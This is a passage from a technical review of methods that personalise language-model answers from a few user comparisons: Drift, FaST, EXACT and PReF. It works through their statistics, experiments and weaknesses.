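Many of Drift's attributes overlap. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), which reuses the list, notes that "direct" often goes with "concise". If Ines cares only about concision and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the more concise answer is usually also the more direct one, so Drift gives her weights of about 0.74 for "concise" and 0.67 for "direct". The weight on "direct" does little harm when Drift predicts her choices between ordinary answers, but when the weights steer a model, it pushes the model towards a firm and directive tone she never asked for. Overlap also leads to double counting. "Humorous", "energetic", "exclamatory" and "emotional" probably all respond to liveliness, which would then be counted several times, while "formal" is counted once.

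It can even reverse a sign. Suppose Ines likes detail, with a weight of 1, and dislikes length, with a weight of −0.8, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. Her preferred answers will on average be more detailed and also slightly longer, because detail usually brings length with it. The averages come out in proportion to

- detail: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28
- length: 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10

so Drift would conclude that she likes long answers. More comparisons would not correct this, and the resulting scores would agree with her real taste on only about 68% of pairs. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives the general condition for naive Bayes: ignoring correlations costs nothing only if the vector of average differences is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which few real datasets would satisfy. But a method that does account for correlations needs enough data to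 estimate their effects, and fifty comparisons are few for attributes this similar.

Unequal scales cause a different problem. A prompt for internet slang probably changes token probabilities far more than a prompt for modesty, so its rewards vary more. Suppose the slang reward has an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 across pairs, while the modesty reward has an average difference of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. Modesty is the better guide to this user's choices, because its average is 0.8 standard deviations from zero and the slang average is only 0.2. But Drift gives slang a weight of 0.93 and modesty 0.37, and because slang also varies ten times as much, it determines nearly every prediction. Log-probabilities also add up over tokens, so long answers tend to produce larger differences and count for more. Dividing each attribute's reward by its standard deviation,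 as Go and colleagues did, would remove much of the problem, but Drift's published algorithm doesn't do this.

Dividing by ‖g‖ also discards how strong the user's preferences are. Someone who tossed a coin for every comparison might have averages of 0.012, −0.005 and 0, and would get the same weights as Ines (0.92, −0.38 and 0). Shrinkage would pull weights based on such weak evidence towards zero or towards those of the average user. Drift doesn't use shrinkage, so it steers equally hard for both people. This does not affect pairwise accuracy, but it does affect the answers people read.

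### The comparison with logistic regression

Kim and colleagues tested their estimator against logistic regression on data from one PRISM participant, user1008, using the same attributes for both methods. Logistic regression was unstable and less accurate when examples were scarce. They conclude that a method should treat preferences as relative.

The tested version labels every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, then fits a classifier to separate the two groups. This ignores which answers were paired. For example, the preferred and rejected answers might have concision rewards of −5 and −8 on one question, and 4 and 1 on another. The preferred answer's reward is 3 higher both times, but no single threshold separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Differences between questions would cancel if the rewards within each pair were subtracted, but here they add noise.

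Kim and colleagues attribute this approach to Go and colleagues, who used a different one. They standardised each attribute, subtracted one answer's scores from the other's, and fitted the logistic regression to the differences with a penalty on large weights. That is the Bradley–Terry model with prompted attributes, and it also treats preferences as relative. The experiment therefore supports keeping the pairs together, but it doesn't show whether Drift's average beats a penalised regression on differences. A heavy enough penalty reproduces Drift's direction, so a well-tuned regression should be at least as good. However, fifty comparisons from one person are too few to tune the penalty, so a developer would have to choose it using other users' data, which Drift doesn't need.

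The average is also easy to update. A developer can add each new comparison to a running total without retraining, and could give older comparisons less weight as the user's tastes change.

### Steering the larger model

To write an answer, Drift keeps about seven attributes, those with the largest positive or negative weights. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more probable. Drift adjusts the larger model's logits:

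new logit = large model's logit + (1/β) · Σ pᵢ · (small model's logit with attribute prompt i − its logit with the plain prompt)

Kim and colleagues set β to 0.5, which doubles the weighted sum. One possible next token for Ines is "basically". If the concise prompt raises its logit in the small model by 0.5 and the formal prompt lowers it by 1, the adjustment is 2 × (0.92 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 1) ≈ 1.7. That makes the word about five times as likely as before, relative to a word that neither prompt affects.

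The formula comes from the exact solution to the RLHF problem, which multiplies the probability of each whole answer by exp(r/β). Nobody can compute that for every possible answer, so Drift applies the same kind of factor to one token at a time. This is an approximation because each step rescales the next token's probabilities without accounting for the text that could follow.

With seven attributes, Drift runs the small model eight times per token and the large model once, while best-of-N sampling with ten candidates needs ten complete answers from the large model. But Drift's two models must split text into the same tokens, which limits which models can be paired. Kim and colleagues paired an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a one-billion-parameter one, and a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with a two-billion-parameter one. Steering raised the average uncertainty about the next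 token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. The researchers write that this can make the output more varied but also risks picking unreliable words, and they recommend sampling only from the most probable tokens.

### Ten personas and six people

The simulated users come from Perspective, a dataset that Kim and colleagues built for this study using material from *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024). Lee, Park and colleagues had collected 66,000 questions and had GPT-4 Turbo answer each one under three system prompts that described different sets of values. Kim and colleagues selected ten of these descriptions as personas, including a seasoned consultant in construction and engineering. They gathered related questions for each persona and had GPT-4 Turbo score the existing answers as that persona would. In each pair, the answer with the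 higher score became the preferred one, even if the scores were 5 and 4. This produced about 7,645 pairs per persona.

Drift and conventional reward models based on the same small language models each learned one persona's preferences from 10 to 500 preference pairs. With fewer than 500 examples, the reward models stayed below 60% accuracy on held-out pairs. Drift with 50 examples was more accurate than a reward model trained on 500, and its accuracy varied less. Drift's accuracy rose sharply up to 100 examples and then levelled off.

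Reward models trained on a persona's full data did better than Drift. The small ones reached nearly 80%, and an eight-billion-parameter model exceeded 85%. The conventional approach overtakes Drift somewhere between 500 and several thousand examples, which matches what Kim and colleagues expect when a user's data is abundant. Drift's plateau is consistent with the arithmetic above, since more comparisons make the averages more precise but cannot add an attribute missing from the list or remove the effect of correlations.

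The PRISM test used 10 to 40 training pairs from each of its six participants. The reward models performed close to chance, while Drift predicted the participants' choices clearly better. The best-known figure, 70% accuracy with 50 examples, is Kim and colleagues' result for user1008 alone, and a participant with little more than 50 pairs has very few left for testing. Their introduction reports this figure in the same sentence as Drift's better result than a reward model trained on 500 examples, but that comparison was made on Perspective, and no PRISM participant supplied close to 500 pairs.

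Other PRISM users were harder to predict. Yu and colleagues ran Drift on randomly chosen participants, with about 16 training pairs each. It scored between 56% and 61% depending on the language model, while a reward model trained on the same person's pairs scored between 50% and 59%.

All of these competing methods used only the same user's examples. None of the experiments includes a reward model trained on pooled data from other people or from the other nine personas. This is a serious gap because a pooled model reached 61% on unseen users in Bose and colleagues' PRISM test. The splits differ, so that result does not show that a pooled model would beat Drift, but it makes it hard to assume that Drift would have a large advantage.

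Kim and colleagues claim in the preprint that Drift beats RLHF baselines, but in the version published in November 2025 they describe its performance as "comparable to standard RLHF methods". Neither description fits these experiments very well, since Drift beat reward models limited to one user's few examples and lost to those with thousands.

### Which attributes, and how many

Kim and colleagues also ran Drift's estimator on five other attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The scores for these attributes came from HelpSteer2, a dataset other researchers had built to train reward models on the same qualities. The five did worse than the 41 prompted attributes on both Perspective and PRISM.

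Kim and colleagues blame the narrow range of the five HelpSteer2 qualities, which is likely a large part of the explanation. The answers in Perspective all come from GPT-4 Turbo, so most pairs probably differ little in correctness or coherence. But the comparison changed both the list of attributes and the way of scoring them, so the result cannot show that prompting measures an attribute as well as dedicated training data would. Prompting the small model for the same five qualities would have separated the effects of the two changes. Adding helpfulness and correctness to the 41 prompted attributes would also have been worthwhile, since Drift otherwise has difficulty representing a person who prefers the accurate answer.

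Kim and colleagues also tested Drift with fewer attributes, cutting the number from 40 to as few as three, with 40 comparisons per user. Accuracy fell only a little with ten attributes, and with five Drift was still more accurate than with the five attributes from HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 comparison favours Drift somewhat, because Drift picked its five for each user from a long list, while the HelpSteer2 five were the same for everybody. Accuracy fell slightly more on PRISM than on Perspective as the list shrank, and Kim and colleagues infer that real people's preferences are more complex than those of simulated personas.

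Drift's long list of attributes still has to include the right ones. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) object in *FaST* that Drift assumes someone already knows which attributes those are.

### Do GPT-4 personas favour attribute-based methods?

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the candidate answers under prompts that called for particular styles, levels of knowledge and values, so the answers differ in ways that prompts can produce, which are the differences Drift's rewards measure. GPT-4 Turbo then chose between the answers by reading a description of the persona, so its preference depended on how well an answer fit that description. A real user may prefer an answer for reasons that no general attribute covers, such as a mention of her home town or a wrong date in the other answer.

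Simulated users are also easier to predict. An eight-billion-parameter model predicted more than 85% of the personas' choices, whereas Liu and colleagues' model of the same size predicted only about 70% of real people's choices. If a persona follows its own taste 85% of the time, its fifty choices carry up to about 20 bits, twice as many as Ines's, so any method learns faster from it.

This advantage has limits, however. Kim and colleagues did not take their 41 attributes from the persona descriptions. No prompt describes a construction consultant, for example, although "engineer" comes close. Most of the answers a persona judged were written for other descriptions, so Drift could not succeed just by spotting which answer GPT-4 had tailored to the persona. The reward models learned from the same consistent labels and still failed with a few hundred examples. Drift also beat them on PRISM,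 where people made the choices.

The personas therefore probably exaggerate how accurate Drift is and how quickly it learns, but its lead over a reward model trained on the same few examples seems to carry over to real people. The original PRISM test had six participants, so it is only weak evidence of the size of that lead. PRISM also suggests that people's descriptions of themselves are a poor substitute for their choices. GPT-4 Turbo predicted about 57% of PRISM choices from what participants had written about themselves and their preferences. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people cannot fully put their tastes into words, but the questionnaire could equally have missed what mattered in these conversations.

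### Answers written with 100 examples

The last experiment evaluates the text Drift generates. Each method learned from 100 of a persona's comparisons, and two judges compared the method's answers with those of the same large model without personalisation. One judge was the reward model trained on the persona's full data, and the other was a GPT model that read the persona's description. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

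| Method | How it uses the 100 comparisons | Win rate against the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | trains a reward model, then the language model by reinforcement learning | 45–48% |
| ARGS | trains a reward model and consults it for each next token | 50–51% |
| DPO | trains the language model directly on the pairs | 51–53% |
| Best-of-N | trains a reward model and keeps the best of ten answers | 52–54% |
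| DPA | trains the language model to follow weights on the HelpSteer2 attributes | 55–56% |
| Drift | weights prompted attributes and adjusts the logits | 61–63% |

The ranges cover both judges and both model families. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, made the answers slightly worse than they were without personalisation. This is unsurprising, since its reward model was barely better than guessing. Best-of-N and ARGS relied on the same kind of reward model and improved the answers only a little.

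Drift's lead thus comes from both a better estimate of the user's taste and a different way of using it. Best-of-N with Drift's own weights as the reward would have shown how much each contributes. A much simpler method, naming the seven highest-weighted attributes in the large model's prompt, would also have shown this. If "You are a concise and informal assistant" works as well as adjusting every logit, the small model is unnecessary once the weights are known.

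The judges are also closely tied to the training data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the comparisons, the first judge was trained on those labels, and the second applied the same descriptions. Kim and colleagues did this so that the evaluation would use the same criteria as the annotation. The results show that Drift's answers suited the personas as GPT-4 simulates them.

For real users, the paper gives only examples. User1008 had asked about the American Civil War as a topic of much disagreement and preferred an answer that acknowledged differences of opinion to one that stressed its own lack of bias. The unsteered Llama model offered "a neutral and fact-based overview". With Drift, the model's answer called the topic sensitive and complex and asked whether she wanted a specific perspective, such as the Confederacy's or the Union's. Kim and colleagues consider this closer to her taste. They may well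 be right, but they could not ask her to confirm it.

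## FaST and EXACT: choosing the attributes and letting them vary with the prompt

Drift assumes that its 41 attributes cover what a user cares about, and that each attribute's importance to that user is the same for every prompt. Two later systems each drop one of these assumptions. FaST, by Thonet and colleagues, has a language model find the attributes in the candidate answers. EXACT, by Yu and colleagues, keeps Drift's list but uses different attributes for different prompts.

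### How FaST finds and weighs features

FaST builds on the compositional preference model of Go and colleagues, which predates Drift and scores an answer by a weighted sum of rated attributes. Three researchers worked on both FaST and the earlier model. To test stability, Go and colleagues trained two compositional models on separate halves of 20,000 comparisons and had one pick the best of up to 256 answers. The other model scored these picks similarly, whereas two conventional reward models disagreed more as the number of candidates grew. Still, the compositional models needed about 500 comparisons to fit just 14 weights each before two separate fits agreed reliably. Go and colleagues chose the attributes by hand and suggested that a language model might discover them instead.

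In FaST, every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, picking a favourite from several prepared answers to each. GPT-4o is given the questions and prepared answers, but not the users' choices. It proposes 20 features and describes the lowest and highest score for each. A small language model then rates every answer on every feature from 1 to 5. FaST averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3 produce a score of 3.6.

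The only thing left to learn about a user is 20 weights. An answer's reward r is the weighted sum of its feature scores, and the chance that the user picks answer k out of K is

P(k) = exp(r_k) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K))

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With four answers whose rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the user picks the best one 53% of the time and the worst 7%. A choice among four can carry up to two bits, so fifty of them give more information about the user's preferences than fifty preference pairs.

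### Accuracy on DnD and ELIP

Thonet and colleagues built two datasets with GPT-4o. In DnD, ten characters from the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* each choose among three actions in 129 situations. In ELIP ("Explain Like I Prefer"), eight users choose among four answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. Each user prefers answers that are child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal, and the eight users cover every combination. GPT-4o made every choice based on a description of the character or user.

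Each method learned from 64 choices by one character in DnD or 50 choices by one user in ELIP. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly when built on Phi-4-Mini, a small language model.

| Method | DnD, training | DnD, new | ELIP, training | ELIP, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| In-context learning | 83.3 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 30.0 |
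| In-context learning, describing the user first | 52.0 | 43.7 | 66.6 | 37.5 |
| Reward model, fully fine-tuned | 96.0 | 63.9 | 99.6 | 72.0 |
| Reward model, low-rank | 73.4 | 60.2 | 81.7 | 71.4 |
| FaST | 75.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 75.3 |

The fully fine-tuned reward model almost memorised its training choices and scored about 30 points lower on new ones, while FaST scored only five or six points lower. Low-rank adaptation reduced the overfitting but did not improve the predictions.

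FaST's lead depends on which model rates the features. With Llama 3.2 3B in place of Phi-4-Mini, FaST scored 63.9% on DnD against 62.6% for the full reward model, and 71.0% against 70.9% on ELIP, effectively a tie. Using a probability-weighted average of the ratings added between 2 and 9 points, with a larger gain for Llama. Modelling the choice among all the options, instead of splitting it into pairs, added at most 1.3 points, so the quality of the ratings mattered more than the choice model.

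In-context learning did badly here partly because the model had to reply with the number of an option, which Thonet and colleagues consider an unnatural task for a language model. When they asked the same kind of small model to write an answer for the user instead, in-context learning came close to the best methods. Much larger models might also predict choices far better.

With fewer examples, FaST still outperformed the full reward model at every size tested, down to eight. On ELIP, it kept its accuracy with only 16 examples. But FaST used Phi and the reward model used Llama, because each method had done best with that language model, so part of the gap may come from the language models. The 20 features also came from a full training questionnaire, even when FaST used only 16 of the user's choices. This adds no work for the user, but someone has to write the questionnaire.

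FaST was not tested against a pooled model either. This hardly matters on ELIP, where the eight users' tastes were designed to cancel out. On DnD, though, some actions may appeal to most characters, and a pooled model would have shown how much of the 69% comes from these shared preferences.

To write answers, FaST fine-tunes a language model for each user. In one version, the model writes ten answers to each training question, trains on the one with the highest reward, and repeats this five times. A GPT-4o-mini judge, given the user's description, preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 77% of the time. Using the reward only to choose the best of ten answers, without fine-tuning, gave 64%. Plain DPO on the user's choices, without features, reached 75% and did slightly better than this version of FaST on ELIP. The features helped more with predicting choices than with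 writing answers. DPO had barely improved on the original model in Drift's test, so its results seem to depend heavily on the data and training settings.

### When the attribute is missing

ELIP incidentally shows what happens when the feature list lacks something users care about. Half its users want concise answers and half want detailed ones, but none of the 20 features GPT-4o proposed measures length. The closest is "precision", which measures how precise and detailed an explanation is. FaST gave precision a weight of −0.27 for the user who wants child-friendly, concise and humorous answers.

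This guess is reasonable given the available features, since detailed answers tend to be long, but the user never asked for imprecision. A weight fitted to a stand-in like this can predict the user's choices fairly well and still steer the writing in the wrong direction.

A simple case shows how much accuracy is lost. Suppose a user cares only about length and a method can measure only precision. If the differences between answers are normally distributed and the two attributes have a correlation of ρ, the method agrees with the user's taste on a share of pairs equal to

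1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 70% for 0.6. More comparisons from the user cannot raise it, because they only improve the estimate of the weight on precision.

A feature's name can also be misleading when the feature is on the list. Grog, a reckless half-orc barbarian in DnD, has his largest weight, 0.35, on "risk_assessment", which is supposed to measure how much an action involves evaluating or reducing danger. His weights for caution and self-preservation are negative, as one would expect. Perhaps the small model gave high scores to actions that were merely risky. A developer who showed Grog his profile, or named its top features in a prompt, would describe him inaccurately.

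Increasing the number of features from 20 to 40 did not improve predictions of new choices in Thonet and colleagues' test. With Phi-4-Mini, the score fell by two to three points when the 20 features were replaced with another set that GPT-4o had proposed from a different selection of questions.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether attributes discovered by a language model could predict real people's choices. The model listed reasons for choosing each of two options, condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, and rated options on them. The researchers then located each dimension in a 4,096-dimensional embedding. About 150 people per experiment made 20 choices, between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. Weights on the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8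 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, and ten directions chosen only because the options varied most along them did about as well as the discovered dimensions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas.

Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test anyone's choices between chatbot answers, but they found that 15 discovered dimensions covered only 6% of the variation in the answers' embeddings. They measured this variation between answers drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of the other 94% is probably due to subject matter. Chatbot answers still seem harder to capture in a short list than films, where ten dimensions covered 15%.

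Other participants could correct what the model inferred about them, for example by removing a statement that they liked suspense. These corrections raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas and did not change it for films, yet people preferred the corrected profile in both cases. A user's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that it predicts well. Participants could also correct only the dimensions already on the list, not add missing ones.

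### Short facts, long advice

Suppose Omar asks for facts half the time and for advice the other half. He prefers short answers when he wants facts and long ones when he wants advice, so his weight for length is −1 for facts and +1 for advice. A method with one weight per attribute estimates a weight near zero, as if Omar did not care about length. Even with five thousand comparisons, it would predict his preferences about length no better than guessing.

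Statisticians call this misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters can match the truth. Estimating a separate weight for each kind of question fixes the problem, but each weight then depends on only 25 of Omar's 50 comparisons, which raises its smallest possible standard error to 0.40. This is clearly worth it for Omar, because estimates of −1 and +1 with a standard error of 0.4 will almost always have the right sign.

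Most people's tastes probably vary less. Let δ be the standard deviation of a user's weight across C equally common contexts, and n the total number of comparisons. Under the same ideal conditions as before, the expected squared errors are

- one weight for everything: δ² + 4/n
- a separate weight for each context: 4C/n

so splitting wins once δ² is greater than 4(C − 1)/n. With fifty comparisons, this gives the following thresholds.

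| Contexts | Comparisons in each | Squared error after splitting | Splitting wins if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Omar's δ is 1, so he would gain even from ten contexts. A user with a δ of 0.3 would gain a little from two contexts and lose from five. The calculation also assumes that the method assigns each prompt to the right context. If it puts a fifth of Omar's questions in the wrong one, the two weights it estimates shrink to about −0.6 and +0.6.

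Neither FaST nor EXACT uses shrinkage, which would avoid the all-or-nothing choice by pulling each context's weight towards the user's overall weight. With a δ of 0.3 and ten comparisons per context, the context's own estimate would count for 18% and the overall weight for the rest.

A better attribute could also solve Omar's problem. If the list included "as long as the question deserves", that attribute might have the same positive weight for him on both facts and advice. So some preferences that seem to change with the prompt may also come from a missing attribute.

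### Do tastes really change with the prompt?

Yu and colleagues show pairs of choices in which one person preferred the longer answer to one prompt and the shorter answer to another. Such examples are easy to find even if tastes never change with the prompt, because people are inconsistent and the answers to each prompt also differ in ways other than length. Showing that a taste depends on the prompt would require many choices by one person in each context.

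*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The topics and writing style of a user's questions helped predict which models that user preferred. This finding compares different users rather than one user's prompts, but it suggests that some of what looks like personal taste comes from what people ask about.

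*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Drift's, gave simulated users preferences that depend on context. One simulated researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr Chen and on computational methods when writing with Dr Park. Language models read eight past conversations and had to infer which preference applied to a new request. The best of ten models, all from early 2025 or before, scored 56 out of 100 on a measure that combines completeness and precision, and 76 when it received only the relevant conversations. Finding those conversations was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Searching by subject may not be enough, because a request about Dr Chen's paper can look almost the same as one about Dr Park's.

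### How EXACT retrieves attributes

EXACT treats every past prompt as its own context. It prepares a user's history in advance:

1. For each past comparison, it tries adding each of 42 attributes to the prompt, as in "Attributes: Concise".
2. It keeps the attribute that most raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
3. It adds a second and a third attribute in the same way and stores all three with the prompt.

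When a new prompt arrives, EXACT converts it into an embedding, finds the most similar past prompt, and adds that prompt's three attributes to the new one. Unlike Drift, EXACT needs no second model while writing. Yu and colleagues report that the extra steps took about 5% of the response time.

Picking three attributes one at a time takes 123 trials per comparison, whereas testing every set of three would take 11,480. On the Reddit summaries, this shortcut achieved 90% to 97% of the best possible score.

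EXACT has to choose all three attributes from one comparison. This is statistically difficult because choosing among 11,480 sets takes 13.5 bits, and a comparison provides at most one bit. The attributes describe how the preferred answer differed from the other, whether or not the user cared about those differences. If Omar picked an answer because it was correct, and it was also short, EXACT may store "concise".

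Yu and colleagues support retrieval with a theorem about the same trade-off as in Omar's case. Pooling all topics leaves an error that never disappears, while the error from estimating each topic separately shrinks with the number of examples on that topic. But the theorem is about estimating the centre of each topic's prompt embeddings and doesn't directly address what the user likes. It also assumes an average over all past prompts on a topic, whereas EXACT relies on a single one.

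### EXACT's results beside Drift's

Yu and colleagues drew ten users at random from PRISM, with about 20 pairs each, and ten from the Reddit summaries, with 20 to 100 pairs each. They trained on 80% of each user's pairs, tested on the rest, and repeated this with three different samples of users. The table gives the range of accuracies across three language models.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
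|---|---|---|
| User's history placed in the prompt | 55–59% | 54–64% |
| Reward model trained on the user's pairs | 50–59% | 54–61% |
| Drift | 56–61% | 56–59% |
| EXACT | 66–67% | 60–66% |

EXACT came first in five of the six comparisons. On the summaries with Qwen2.5, the user's own reward model beat it by half a point.

Each PRISM sample has only about 40 test pairs, from ten users with about four each, so chance alone should move its accuracy by around 7 points. The paper reports standard deviations of about 1 point or less between samples, which is hard to reconcile with so few pairs. A more realistic standard error over all three samples is about 4 points, while EXACT's lead over Drift on PRISM is 5 to 10 points.

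A more serious problem is that the same prompt can appear in both training and test data. A PRISM participant who liked answer A best out of four produces the pairs A over B, A over C and A over D. Yu and colleagues shuffled all of a user's pairs before splitting them, so the first two pairs could end up in the training data and the third in the test data. EXACT would then retrieve the same prompt, with attributes it had chosen because they favour answer A. That would raise its accuracy without showing that it can handle a new question. Drift benefits less because it averages over all the pairs. Keeping all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split would show how much this matters.

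The test of retrieval has the same weakness. When EXACT used one set of attributes for all of a user's summaries, accuracy fell to between 54% and 57%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that tastes shift with the topic. But part of the drop could come from losing the benefit of repeated prompts. Another part could come from how the single set was chosen, since it may have been the one that best fitted a single comparison.

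The EXACT case studies are also consistent with a taste that stays the same across prompts. For each of three labellers, EXACT matched nearly all the test prompts to one of two past prompts, which had different sets of attributes. But for two of the labellers, both sets included "concise", so they may like short summaries whatever the prompt.

To evaluate written answers, Gemini 3 Flash used each user's past choices to compare each system's new summaries with those from the same underlying model without personalisation. EXACT won 72% to 78% of the time and Drift 66% to 69%. This suggests that naming attributes in the prompt can work at least as well as adjusting the probability of every token. But the two systems also chose their attributes differently, and the labellers were not asked which summaries they preferred.

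## PReF: reward functions learned from earlier users, and questions chosen for the new one

Drift, FaST and EXACT score answers on named attributes, so a person or a language model has to think of each attribute first. PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), by Shenfeld and colleagues, instead learns its attributes from earlier users' choices. If some users reliably prefer one answer in a pair and others reliably prefer the other, the two answers differ in something people disagree about, even if nobody has named it. PReF learns a few reward functions that account for these disagreements. It then uses a new user's responses to 10 to 20 questions, chosen for that user, to estimate how much weight they give each function.

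### A table of users and pairs

Consider a table with a row for every earlier user and a column for every pair of answers. Each cell holds the log-odds that the user picks the first answer, which under the Bradley–Terry model equal the difference between the two answers' rewards for that user. If only concision and informality matter, that difference can be calculated by taking how much the answers differ in each trait, multiplying by the weight the user gives that trait, and adding the two results.

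| User and weights | Pair 1, differences (2, 0) | Pair 2, differences (0, 1) | Pair 3, differences (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Chloe (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Ana picks the first answer in pair 1 about 88% of the time and Chloe about 12%. In every row, the third number is half the first minus the second. With a thousand users and a thousand pairs, two suitable columns would still determine all the others. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank. Reward factorisation works backwards from the table to the users' weights and the pairs' differences.

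In practice, the table contains single choices, recorded as 1 or 0, instead of log-odds, and most cells may be empty. PReF therefore works in three steps:

1. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table of choices as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one number per user by one number per pair. PReF keeps the strongest six or eight patterns.
2. A small language model learns to predict the pairs' numbers from the text of the prompts and answers. Without this step, PReF could not score an answer that no earlier user had judged.
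3. Training then adjusts the language model and the users' weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty discourages large user weights.

The third step could start from random numbers, but it multiplies two sets of unknowns, and such problems have many poor solutions that small adjustments cannot escape. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out the SVD, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

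The factorisation is also not unique. Doubling every difference and halving every weight leaves the table unchanged. So does replacing concision and informality with their sum and their difference, as long as the weights change to match. The penalty made training more stable, but it does not strictly fix the scale, since the basis functions could keep growing while the weights shrink. It also doesn't rule out rotations, because they leave the sum of squared weights the same. The combined reward therefore has a fixed meaning, but a single basis function does not. To interpret the basis, Shenfeld and colleagues took the directions along which answers varied most and had GPT-4 describe the answers at each end. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the traits they had used to create the data.

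### Fitting Ines with a fixed basis

Once the basis is fixed, a new user such as Ines has only six or eight unknown weights. PReF finds the weights w that minimise

loss = −Σ log P(Ines's choice) + (β/2) · (w₁² + w₂² + …)

This is logistic regression with a penalty, and it has a single best solution that a computer finds almost instantly.

The penalty pulls Ines's weights towards zero, where the model gives every answer an even chance, whereas the shrinkage described earlier pulls them towards the average user's weights. PReF therefore has no default preferences, and after one or two answers it may predict worse than a pooled model, which reflects what most people like.

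### Choosing the next question

PReF measures what it still doesn't know about Ines with the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. A steep rise means that her answers have pinned down that combination of weights. If d is the list of differences for one answered pair and p the predicted chance of her choice, then

H = β·I + Σ p(1 − p) · d·dᵀ

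where I is the identity matrix and d·dᵀ is the table of products of the entries of d. For a single weight, each answer adds p(1 − p)x², the Fisher information from the earlier calculation.

Suppose β is 1 and Ines has judged three pairs, with differences in concision and informality of (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). She picked the less concise answer in the first pair and the more concise one in the other two. Her estimated weights are then 0.25 for concision and 0 for informality, and p(1 − p) is about 0.235 for each pair. The off-diagonal entries of H cancel, which leaves

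- concision: 1 + 0.235 × (4 + 4 + 4) = 3.8
- informality: 1 + 0.235 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 1.5

The approximate standard error of each weight is one divided by the square root of its entry.

| Stage | Error in concision weight | Error in informality weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After three answers | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| After another pair that differs by 2 in concision | 0.46 | 0.83 |
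| After a pair that differs by 2 in informality | 0.51 | 0.64 |

PReF next selects a question about informality, because a fourth one about concision would add little information. In general, it selects a question along the direction in which H is smallest, which is often a mixture of basis functions. If the concise answers so far had always been informal too, the least certain direction would be concise and formal against long and informal. A question comparing those two would separate a taste for concision from a taste for informality, which the earlier questions had not done.

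PReF can then steer a language model to write one answer at each end of this direction, or pick a suitable pair of answers from a prepared pool. In tests with simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

### Five answers against a pooled model

Most of PReF's evidence comes from two datasets in which GPT-4o played the users. For the first, Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise, or polite and rude. Each combination of two traits from different pairs defined one user, for 84 in all. Each user judged the same 100 pairs of answers, giving 8,400 choices. Shenfeld and colleagues set aside a fifth of the users and a fifth of the answer pairs for testing, which left roughly 5,400 choices for learning the basis.

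The second dataset uses PRISM's prompts and participant profiles but not the participants' choices, because PReF needs different people to judge the same pairs and PRISM participants rarely did. Instead, GPT-4o used the profiles to make about 110,000 choices on the participants' behalf, 50 for each of 2,262 pairs, which filled only 3% of the table. These preferences are also simulated, and they may differ a lot from the participants' real choices, since Kim and colleagues' similar attempt to predict PRISM choices from self-descriptions did little better than guessing.

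The main baseline was a pooled model trained on all the earlier users' choices. The tests of Drift and FaST had no such baseline. PReF overtook the pooled model after five answers from a new user, and with fewer than ten answers its AUC was 10–15% higher. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. PReF's written responses also won more often against unpersonalised ones, by around 10% on PRISM and over 25% on Attributes.

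The way the Attributes dataset is built favours PReF in the comparison. As on ELIP, opposite tastes cancel out, so a pooled model can learn only the preferences GPT-4o expresses regardless of which user description it is given. The PRISM profiles are less artificial, so the smaller gain there is probably a better guide to how much PReF helps.

PRISM participants had also written instructions for how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Answers generated with these instructions in the prompt won 61.9% of comparisons against unpersonalised answers, while PReF's answers won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results, so this mostly shows that PReF learned GPT-4o's predictions of what each participant would prefer.

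The claim that PReF needs "up to x30 fewer answers" than "the standard RLHF approach" is based on a different baseline, a reward model trained only on the new user's own choices. That model needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The figure in the main text is 25 times fewer. Like LoRe, PReF reduces the new user's effort, not the total amount of data.

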